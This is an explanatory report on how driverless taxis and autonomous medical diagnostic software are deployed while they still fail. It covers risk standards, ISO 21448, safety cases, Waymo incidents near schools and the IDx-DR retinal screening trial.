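# Deploying autonomous systems that still fail: safety cases, operating limits, staged rollout and incident reporting in self-driving vehicles and medical AI

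## Why systems are deployed while they still fail

Companies in the United States have put driverless taxis and autonomous diagnostic devices into ordinary use while knowing some of the ways they fail. The taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and the devices read medical images and return results that no doctor has to confirm. To manage the risk, developers and regulators decide how much may remain, argue in writing that the system stays below that level, limit where and for whom it works, and monitor it once it is running.

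An automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software, drives Waymo's taxis within set limits and without a human driver. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The taxi sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. There was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US.

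The medical example is IDx-DR, software used in primary care offices to examine photographs of the retina. It reports whether a patient with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report that it detected the disease in 173 of the 198 trial patients who had it and gave the other 25 a "not detected" result. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised the software based partly on that trial.

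Waymo describes its system as Level 4, on a scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering body SAE International maintains. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, reproduces the scale in its standard ISO 21448. The levels differ in who does which part of the driving:

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while a driver watches the road.
- At Level 3 the system watches the road as well, but a person must be ready to take over.
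- At Level 4 the system also handles its own fallback when something goes wrong, so nobody on board needs to be able to drive. It does so only inside an operational design domain, the conditions of road, place, weather, time and traffic that its developer specified.
- Level 5 drops that last restriction.

The remote worker in Austin does not change the classification. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's account of its own method, explains that remote staff supply information and direction while the ADS keeps performing the whole driving task. The drawback of Level 4 is that no driver sits behind the wheel to catch a mistake. IDx-DR has the same drawback, since no clinician has to review the images after it does.

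### Failure, hazard and risk

A failure mode is a particular way in which a system goes wrong, such as driving past a stopped school bus or returning "not detected" for a diseased eye. An edge case, which people often confuse with a failure mode, is a rare or unusual situation that the system may handle badly. Many failure modes occur in ordinary situations, such as when a school bus is picking up children just before eight on a Monday morning.

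A hazard is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm, but several things have to happen first. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever in the scene caused the mistake. It exposes a weakness in the system's perception, which leads to hazardous behaviour, in this case a sudden, needless stop. Somebody gets hurt only if another vehicle is close behind and its driver cannot avoid the collision. Favarò and colleagues trace the same sequence for Waymo's cars and note that a developer can measure performance at any point in it. In Austin, the hazardous behaviour occurred but did not lead to harm.

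ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the two for each hazard and add up the results:

R = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that hazard i ends in harm, and sᵢ is how bad that harm is. For a fleet, pᵢ is the expected number of harmful events over some distance. The figures below are invented for an imaginary fleet.

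| Hazard | Harmful events per million miles | Severity | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for no reason; minor bump from behind | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Misjudges a gap at a junction; serious side collision | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |
| Passes a school bus and strikes a child | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Total | | | 6 |

If the developer improves the braking software and removes nine bumps in ten, the total falls to 4.2. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safety measures. If the fleet had driven ten million test miles before the improvement, the log would show about twenty bumps, probably no side collisions, and almost certainly no injured child, even though the last two made up two thirds of the risk at that point.

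The values in the table's severity column depend on a judgement. Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo draws on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Such a scale ranks injuries but doesn't determine how many bruises are as bad as one death, so somebody has to choose the 1,000 in the table.

Probabilities can also mislead, because dangerous conditions tend to occur together. Suppose children stand near the road on 1% of miles and a stopped school bus appears on 0.01%. If the two were independent, they would coincide on one mile in a million. But children are nearly always there when a school bus stops, so the true figure is close to one mile in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that ISO 21448 obliges developers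 to account for this dependence before they argue that a scenario is low-risk because it is rare.

A single total also averages over very different situations. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) separates the "macroscopic" risk that a technology poses to society on average from the "microscopic" risk in one particular scenario. A fleet may crash less than human drivers overall and still be dangerous around school buses.

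### When nothing is broken

Some failures are malfunctions, in which a part such as a sensor breaks, or the software departs from its specification, for example when a programming error makes it send the wrong command. Carmakers handle malfunctions under an older standard, ISO 26262, which assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended.

That assumption is often the weak point for driverless cars. A car can behave dangerously even when every component works as designed. ISO calls the cause a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 is meant to address. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides these insufficiencies into incomplete requirements and technical limitations. An incomplete requirement might be an uncommon road sign missing from the specification, so that the car has no proper response to it. A technical limitation might be a sensor with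 too short a range.

ISO acknowledges that insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but the remedies are different. A second identical computer is a good defence if the first one breaks down, but it doesn't help when the software misreads school buses, because the copy will misread them in the same way. The developer has to change the software or the sensors, or keep the car out of that situation.

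The same distinction applies in medicine. The FDA's decision summary for IDx-DR, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, lists two causes of a missed diagnosis, failure of the software and failure of the diagnostic algorithm. The 25 missed patients look like failures of the algorithm. The device cannot detect damage outside its images, and the experts who set the reference diagnosis used photographs covering more than twice the area of retina that it analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest this difference as one likely reason why the device did worse than a near-identical version had done in the laboratory.

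The Austin incident is harder to classify because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and a person gave the wrong answer. It still falls within the scope of ISO 21448, which covers remote assistance that can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts every scenario that a vehicle might meet by two questions: does the developer know about it, and does it lead to hazardous behaviour? *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives the resulting areas in their usual order:

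1. Known safe: the developer has examined the scenario and the system copes.
2. Known unsafe: the developer knows that the system behaves hazardously here.
3. Unknown unsafe: the system would behave hazardously, and nobody has found out yet.
4. Unknown safe: nobody has examined the scenario, but the system would cope.

Development is meant to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2 by finding them, and from area 2 to area 1 by fixing them. Favarò and colleagues call the first move "discovery". The two unsafe areas call for different evidence. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, a developer must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, whereas for unknown ones only statistical testing can show that the risk is low enough. A failure can still occur on the road after it becomes known. By January 2026 the school-bus failure was clearly in area 2, since the federal vehicle regulator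 had opened an evaluation of such incidents the previous October.

Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, whatever their risk, so a smaller area 3 does not necessarily mean a much safer system. A developer could remove a thousand harmless scenarios and leave the one that kills people. The size also cannot be measured directly. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard offers sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk but none for determining the size of the hazardous set. And if traffic rules change, a manoeuvre known to be safe may become unsafe, which is one reason ISO requires developers to define a monitoring process before release.

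Keeping a car off the road would empty both unsafe areas. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) therefore adds the condition that the unsafe areas must be shrunk while the system stays reasonably available for use. Much of the practical toolkit is meant to meet that condition. Some tools shrink an unsafe area, some only contain the harm that can come from it, and a few are used to judge whether the others are sufficient.

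| Tool | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion (a condition set in advance) | 2 and 3 | Fixes how low the risk must be |
| Safety case (a structured argument with evidence) | 2 and 3 | Justifies the claim that the risk is that low |
| Operational design domain; for a medical device, its intended use | 2, and part of 3 | Contains: keeps the system out of situations it may not handle |
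| Safe stop and remote assistance | 2 and 3 | Contains: limits harm once the system detects trouble |
| Measuring failure rates | 2 and 3 | Estimates the risk from both areas together |
| Silent trial (a medical AI runs on live data, its output hidden from staff) | 3 | Shrinks: finds failures before they can affect care |
| Staged rollout | 3 | Contains exposure while new failures come to light |
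| Incident reporting | 3 | Shrinks: turns unknown failures into known ones |
| Recall or software update | 2 | Shrinks: turns known failures into fixed ones |
| Change control plan agreed in advance | 3 | Contains: restricts updates that could bring in new failures |

Safe stops and remote assistance help only if the system detects that something is wrong, so they do not help when a car misreads a scene with full confidence.

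### The argument for deployment

Developers and regulators rarely set out their whole reasoning in one place. Put together from their documents, it has four premises.

1. **Perfection is unattainable.** Favarò and colleagues start from the observation that no activity in life is free of risk, and they expect no driving system ever to be beyond improvement. A rule that demanded zero failures would keep every such system off the road for good, human drivers included.

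2. **Waiting has costs.** Abràmoff and colleagues put the number of people in the United States who lose vision to diabetic retinopathy at more than 24,000 a year, and fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. A device that misses some patients can still find disease in people whom nobody would otherwise have examined. For cars, the supposed cost of waiting is the crashes that human drivers go on having. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, is guarded on this point: NHTSA credits the technology with "the potential to advance safety". Waiting may also teach the developer less than one would hope. Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that some of the data the standard calls for, such as what sets off emergency reactions in everyday use, can come only from vehicles in customers' hands.

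3. **The remaining failures are known well enough, bounded and watched.** "Well enough" allows for failures that nobody has found, provided that testing shows them to be rare. Bounds may come from operating limits or from the nature of the harm itself. The FDA called missed diagnoses the principal risk of IDx-DR, then reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so that a later screening gives another chance to catch it. A car passing a school bus offers no second chance of that kind, and its bounds have to come from somewhere else.

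4. **The operator can intervene.** A company that runs its own fleet can halt the cars, withdraw them from a district or change their software. In December 2025 Waymo informed NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles over the school-bus failure. With IDx-DR the opportunity lies largely with the doctor, who can refer the patient or repeat the test.

If all four hold and the residual risk is low enough by some agreed standard, deploying the system within limits is justified even though it will sometimes fail.

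The first two premises would be as true of a terrible driving system as of a good one, so they show only that the existence of failures does not decide whether a system should be deployed. Whether a particular taxi belongs on a particular street depends on the third and fourth premises, which are factual claims about one system and one company and can turn out to be false. New kinds of failure may keep appearing long after the developer thought the list was nearly complete, or a failure may return after a fix is released. The fourth premise also depends on the third, because nobody can intervene against a failure that the monitoring did not detect.

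### Who checks the argument before first use

In the United States, whether a system needs federal authorization before it is sold depends on the product. A carmaker certifies for itself that a vehicle complies with the federal motor vehicle safety standards and needs no federal approval of the design (NHTSA, 2020). Those standards hardly covered driving software, and as of January 2025 no federal regulations specifically governed autonomous vehicles, according to *NHTSA proposes rules for US vehicles with automated driving systems* (James, 2025). *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) adds that manufacturers do not agree on design standards either, which makes it hard to evaluate their vehicles uniformly. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* leaves the regulation of drivers and vehicle operation to the states, which may use that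 power to require a permit before a driverless service starts. IDx, by contrast, needed FDA's authorization before it could market IDx-DR for this use. It filed its request in January 2018 under the De Novo procedure, which is meant for new types of device, and FDA completed its review that April. In 2021 comments to the Department of Transportation, Waymo proposed an intermediate approach in which developers would have to produce a detailed safety case but would certify it themselves, according to Favarò and colleagues.

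## How much remaining risk is acceptable

Anyone checking a developer's safety argument needs a standard of acceptable risk. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) wrote that there is no standard way to define safety, in transport or in general. Five standards matter most for driverless vehicles and medical AI, and a system can meet one and fail another.

### Five standards

Road-vehicle standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the context. Waymo uses this definition. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, quote similar wording from the European Union's type-approval rules, which require freedom from "unreasonable risk" and compare the system with a "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle". The definition contains no number. Favarò,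 Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, explain how Waymo applies it but give no numerical targets because, in their view, industry and regulators have yet to agree on minimum benchmarks. The vagueness is useful because a fleet that crashed half as often as human drivers but routinely drove past stopped school buses could still be judged unsafe if society found that behaviour intolerable.

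That fleet would meet the standard of positive risk balance, which requires a system to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing. How strict the standard is depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. The national average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones, so a system slightly better than average may be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Op den Camp and de Gelder use a stricter baseline, a human driving a state-of-the-art vehicle.

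GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") comes from French railway engineering. It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one already in service. "Globally" means that a worse result on one hazard can be offset by a better result on another. If a company replaced its driverless taxis with a cheaper model that crashed more often than the old one but less often than human drivers, the new model would satisfy positive risk balance but fail GAMAB.

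ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a principle from British health and safety law. It requires the operator to keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Some risks are too high to tolerate, however difficult they are to reduce. A self-driving car that is safer than human drivers still fails ALARP if its operator has not made an inexpensive safety improvement. ALARP can permit a system no safer than its predecessor, provided the risk is tolerable and every further measure would be grossly disproportionate.

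Medical regulators use a benefit-risk judgement. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, a manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and then reduces the risks. If a risk still exceeds those criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. The FDA weighs a device's probable health benefits against its probable risks. A rule requiring accuracy equal to a specialist's examination might have excluded IDx-DR, the retinal screening software, because of the patients it missed. With a benefit-risk judgement, regulators can weigh those misses against the wider screening the software makes possible.

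A hypothetical fleet shows how widely the standards differ. Over a given distance, human drivers would have killed 100 people, the company's previous driverless model would have killed 50, and its new model kills 60. Of those 60 deaths, 15 are of a kind that human drivers almost never cause. Adding a $200 sensor to each car would prevent 10 of the 60. Equipping the fleet's 100,000 cars would cost $20 million, or $2 million for each death prevented, which would be hard to call grossly disproportionate.

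| Standard | Verdict on the new model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Open | Somebody must judge whether the 15 deaths of a new kind are acceptable |
| Positive risk balance | Pass | 60 is less than 100 |
| GAMAB | Fail | 60 is more than 50 |
| ALARP | Fail until the company fits the sensor | A reasonable improvement is still available |
| Benefit-risk | Open | Depends on the value of other benefits, such as transport for people who cannot drive |

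With the sensor, deaths fall to 50, the same as for the previous model. GAMAB's name suggests that matching the previous model is enough, but Op den Camp and de Gelder describe GAMAB as a requirement to exceed the existing system, so even the GAMAB verdict depends on which wording is used.

### The argument that delay costs lives

The best-known case for a permissive standard is RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation in the US. They compared a policy of allowing driverless cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with a policy of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their argument runs as follows:

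1. Human drivers kill a great many people. In 2016 more than 37,000 people died on US roads.
2. Driverless cars could go on sale when they are only slightly safer than the average driver, and would save some lives at once.
3. The cars improve with experience. A large fleet meets more roads, weather and traffic than a small test fleet does, so it improves faster.
4. Reaching 75% or 90% with test fleets alone would therefore take many years.
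5. People replace their cars slowly, so a late launch also delays the point at which most driving is automated.
6. A strict threshold therefore costs more lives than it saves.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, document the model behind the comparison. The user supplies assumptions about growth in traffic, the spread of driverless cars, how safe they are at first and how fast they improve, whether existing cars can receive upgrades, and how the safety of other cars changes. The model then estimates deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. Stripped to its core, the calculation for year t is:

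D(t) = M(t) × [a(t) × r_A(t) + (1 − a(t)) × r_H(t)]

Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers and account for 10% of the distance driven. Road deaths fall by 1%, or about 370 a year at the 2016 level. If automated cars have 90% fewer deaths per mile and account for 80% of the distance, deaths fall by 72%, or more than 26,000 a year. Almost all the benefit comes long after launch, when the cars are much safer and much more common.

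RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, against the average driver | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of miles automated after | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

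From 2040, the cars in the two scenarios are about equally safe. The early launch keeps its advantage mainly because its cars have had twenty years to spread, so slow adoption explains at least as much of the result as learning on the road does.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. In most of them, launching self-driving cars early saved more lives in the near term than waiting. Over the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, though the totals were sometimes comparable. Running many scenarios gives stronger evidence than comparing two hand-picked ones, but each scenario still assumes its inputs, including how fast the cars will improve and how quickly people will buy them.

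The third premise, about learning, is the most open to challenge. If a developer can learn nearly as much from a few thousand cars in a few cities as from millions on general sale, it can achieve much of the improvement while exposing far fewer people to risk. RAND's analysis centred on comparing wide sale with waiting, not on this middle course. The second premise is also harder to satisfy than it looks. RAND attributes more than 90% of crashes to human error, but replacing the driver removes only those errors, and the software may add its own. Kalra herself noted that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

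She thought the right threshold for launching was "probably somewhere in between" just better than average and nearly perfect. Launching as soon as the cars beat the average was risky because a serious crash could cause a backlash that halted the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, and stated that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

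### When the risk moves to other people

RAND's comparison counts deaths without regard to who dies. The hypothetical fleet cuts deaths from 100 to 60. It prevents 55 of the original deaths, but 15 other people die in ways that human drivers would almost never have caused.

Suppose that all 15 are pedestrians whom the software failed to recognise:

| | Deaths with human drivers | Old kinds of death with the fleet | New kind | Total with the fleet |
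|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 15 | 60 |

The change makes occupants much safer, but pedestrian deaths rise by 35%. Positive risk balance allows this because it depends only on the total in the bottom row. Pedestrians have good reason to object, especially those who never ride in the taxis.

A defender can reply that nearly every safety measure creates some new victims. Early airbags killed some children in front seats, but they saved many more people than they killed. Nobody could have known beforehand whom airbags would save or kill, so each person can reasonably ask only that their own risk goes down. This argument works if the 15 new deaths are all among occupants, whose deaths would then total 48 instead of 80, but it fails for the pedestrians in the table. It also doesn't excuse leaving the new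 failure unfixed, and carmakers did redesign the airbags.

A developer who relies on a net gain in safety should show the result for each exposed group as well as the total. Waymo does some of this internally. According to Favarò and colleagues, its pre-release review examines interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users separately, and breaks predicted collisions down by severity. Without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how large an increase in risk to one group would stop a release.

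### Careless driving and a good average

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object to net-risk reasoning on different grounds. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, they argue that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. A motorist who runs a red light and injures someone cannot escape blame by pointing to twenty years of safe driving, and in their view a company cannot escape it by pointing to its fleet's crash rate.

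In late 2025 a Waymo taxi in San Francisco killed a neighbourhood cat called KitKat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Video shows the cat under the stationary car for several seconds while a woman crouches beside the car, trying to coax the animal out. The car then pulls away. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed something was wrong. A count of human injuries would leave this case out, even though the same behaviour around a toddler would matter a great deal.

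Some regulation already applies to individual events. Op den Camp and de Gelder cite a United Nations rule that an automated system must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. To apply it, an assessor has to work out which collisions a safe and competent human could have prevented. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe this as an open research topic.

Koopman and Widen's point is compatible with letting a fleet operate despite occasional carelessness. A state could permit the fleet because of its overall record and still hold the company liable for each negligent act, as it does with licensed human drivers. Critics could fairly object to a ban after every bad act, because it would return the driving to people who are careless more often.

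Single acts also matter for a practical reason. If a driverless car fails to stop for a school bus, every car with the same software may do the same in the same circumstances, whereas one motorist's failure is little evidence about other motorists. The company therefore needs to find the cause even if the crash rate hasn't changed.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, reach a similar position about robots that keep learning after their release. A robot may come very close to what people want and still do something that they find unacceptable, so getting closer on average is not enough. They would accept the residual risk only if it is limited and justified, and if people can revise their assessment of it later.

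### Bystanders who never agreed

A patient in a clinical trial hears about the risks, agrees to take part and may withdraw. Someone who orders a driverless taxi at least chooses to get in. People crossing the street have no such choice and get no ride in return for the risk. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, says in the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) that Californians "are taking on a lot of that trial and error".

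Defenders of driverless cars point out that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, including newly licensed teenagers. Society gives permission collectively, through laws and permits. If a driverless car does lower a pedestrian's risk, it is hard to see why she would refuse it.

Both points are reasonable, but the second assumes what early deployment is partly meant to establish. While the evidence is thin, the public is accepting an uncertain risk, which could be higher than before for some groups. Collective permission may also leave out the people most affected. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Austin's district had to repeat its request and was considering legal action. These officials came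 about as close as anyone could to representing the exposed children, but they had no power to make Waymo comply.

Getting consent from every pedestrian is impossible, so it cannot be a condition for using any vehicle. But the objection that bystanders have not consented can support requiring stronger evidence of safety before exposing them than before exposing volunteers, and allowing some local say over when and where the cars run.

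### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, passed between it and the large SUV ahead, and crossed quickly into the Waymo's path. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

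Waymo presented the collision as evidence of its system's benefit. In a statement that Blad quotes, the company said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car had less than a fifth of the energy at impact that it would have had at 14 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed.

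The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. The NTSB has since examined footage from the car and from a school camera, but its preliminary account gives no impact speed and doesn't assess the comparison with a human driver.

Federal regulators are also looking at what happened before the girl appeared. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened its investigation, examines whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. Waymo's comparison appears to leave this out. It measures how well a model human responds in "this same situation", whereas a careful parent might have approached the queue more slowly.

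A rough calculation from Waymo's own figures shows that small differences in approach speed matter here. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount over a given distance. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that started braking at the same point from less than about 16 mph, the square root of 253, would have stopped before reaching the girl. The figures are rounded and the calculation ignores her own movement, so it can't show for certain what would have happened. But the NTSB places the crash only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, which a car at 17 mph would have left less than two seconds earlier.

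The car was driving well within the 25 mph speed limit when it hit the child. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones and many humans do not. The car may therefore have approached and braked well compared with the average driver. Its braking also looks excellent by the European rules' standard of a "competent and carefully driven" vehicle, but it may have approached too fast to meet that standard.

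The investigations have not resolved this. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by early September 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome. NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars pass through school zones, how it identifies those zones and their speed limits, and how the cars detect groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the spaces for the answers are blank.

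Waymo's general answer to such disputes is that a developer needs both aggregate measures, which estimate how much harm the fleet does, and event-level measures, which test whether its behaviour is acceptable in a given scenario. Favarò and colleagues call choosing between them a "false choice", and the twelve criteria in Waymo's release review include both kinds. This approach is sensible. It means that a low injury rate would not by itself show that the car in Santa Monica behaved acceptably, and that the fleet could still be no more dangerous than human drivers even though one child was injured.

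It leaves open what should happen when the two kinds of measure disagree. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that no one can yet combine the risks from all sources into a single figure. Someone at Waymo therefore has to judge whether a strong overall record is enough to release software that still approaches a school a little too fast. The company has not published the point at which it would decide against release.

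## How a safety case is built and tested

Once a developer has chosen a standard of acceptable risk, it has to show that its system meets that standard. The usual tool is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers of driverless cars borrowed the idea from older industries, some of which adopted it after a disaster. Favarò and colleagues cite the inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people in 1988.

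### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

A safety case has five kinds of part:

- A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car detects stopped school buses".
- Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, analyses or driving records.
- The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.
- Context fixes where the claim is meant to hold, for example on the streets of one city with one version of the software.
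- An assumption is something the author relies on without proving it, for example that the bus's warning lights work.

A safety case needs evidence, such as ten thousand successful tests, and an explanation of why success in those tests gives good reason to expect success on the road. The flaw in a weak case is usually in that explanation.

Authors can present a safety case as prose, a table or a diagram. The usual diagram format is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle. A parallelogram below it holds the "strategy", which explains how the author splits the goal into smaller ones. The author keeps splitting goals until a piece of evidence, drawn as a circle, can support each one directly. Context and assumptions are attached at the side, and a small diamond marks a goal that is not yet supported.

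Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, build a small GSN case for a driverless truck that meets conditions it was not designed for, such as heavy snow. Their starting template has two goals, that the truck measures the conditions correctly and that it recognises they are outside its limits. They add a third, that the truck carries out a safe stop. Without this third goal, the evidence could fully support the other two even if the truck recognised the snow and kept driving. Laying the argument out in small steps makes such an omission easier to spot, though someone still has to look for it.

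### A worked fragment: the stopped school bus

The following fragment of a safety case is invented for illustration. Its top claim is that the vehicle does not pass a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing. The context is one city, that city's traffic law and one software release. The assumption is that bus drivers switch the lights on when they should.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
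|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects the bus and its signals | Tests on recorded encounters at various distances, in sun, rain and darkness, with the bus partly hidden | The recordings show only one district's buses, and another district mounts its lights differently |
| The vehicle stays stopped until the signals go off | Simulations and closed-course tests with a real bus, repeated for each software release | The vehicle moves off when the car in front does, or when children pause before crossing |
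| If the vehicle asks a person for help, the help is correct | Checks on a sample of past answers, training records, drills with difficult images | A worker answers wrongly and the vehicle acts on the answer |

Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. A defeater can count against the claim itself, as a video of the car driving past a bus would. It can also cast doubt on the evidence, as would the discovery that the test recordings were wrongly labelled. Or it can weaken the inference from the evidence to the claim, as in the first row, where even flawless tests would give little reason for confidence in the other district.

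The three subclaims must also be strong enough in combination. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters with stopped buses, the vehicle fails to detect the bus once and moves off too early twice. It also asks for help in 100 of those encounters and acts on a wrong answer in two. Each part works at least 98% of the time, but the vehicle still passes five buses in 10,000, or one in 2,000. A fleet that met 200 stopped buses a day would pass one about every ten days. The top claim therefore needs an acceptance criterion that sets how many violations the developer will tolerate, because no test can establish that the vehicle never passes a stopped bus.

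The fragment has a gap much like the one in the truck template. A vehicle could detect the bus and always stay stopped after stopping, yet brake too late and roll past it. A reviewer should insist on a fourth subclaim, that the vehicle stops in time, supported by braking tests on wet and sloping roads.

### Keeping the argument up to date

Tim Kelly contrasts two ways of producing a safety case. In the older way, engineers finish the design and then write the argument. In the way he prefers, they write a preliminary version after reviewing the system's requirements, an interim version after the initial design and first tests, and an operational version before the system enters service. This helps the developer find gaps in the argument while a sensor can still be changed cheaply. Loba and colleagues, who draw on Kelly's work, report from experience that the older way is widespread in the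 car industry.

The case can also become outdated after release. One remedy is a safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a threshold that triggers an investigation. For the truck, Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often it fails to detect snowfall. For the school-bus fragment, the indicator might be the share of encounters in which the vehicle moves before the bus's signals turn off.

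A breach may mean that the threshold, rather than the vehicle, needs changing. Loba and colleagues expect that, early in commercial service, developers will sometimes find they based a threshold on poor assumptions and will recalibrate it. That is reasonable, but it is also the easiest response for a company under pressure to keep its cars running. A developer that loosens a threshold should record why, and somebody outside the team responsible for the feature should agree to the change.

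### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

Waymo's safety framework is the set of methods and decision rules that staff use to approve each release, and its safety case is the argument that those methods, applied properly, produce safe releases. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the safety case as documenting and "pressure-testing" the framework, while crash data gathered after deployment show whether the predictions came true. This suits a company that updates its software often, because it doesn't have to make the whole argument again for each release, but a blind spot in the methods affects every release they approve.

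Both rest on twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues set out in their 2025 paper. They fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Process | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and verified the remedies |
| Process | Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
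| Process | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
| Process | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have resolved all bugs in scope, judging each by its worst plausible outcome |
| Process | Risk management | Whether staff review and resolve risks above "very low" on time |
| Predicted performance | Collision avoidance testing | How the system does against a reference driver model when another road user creates the danger |
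| Predicted performance | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against an adjusted human benchmark |
| Predicted performance | Impeded progress | How often and how long cars stop improperly, get stranded or drive too slowly |
| Predicted performance | Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and violation rates for the rules that Waymo gives priority |
| Predicted performance | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
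| Predicted performance | High-severity assessment | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Field monitoring | Field safety | Whether staff catch new risks on the road and can restrict or suspend the service |

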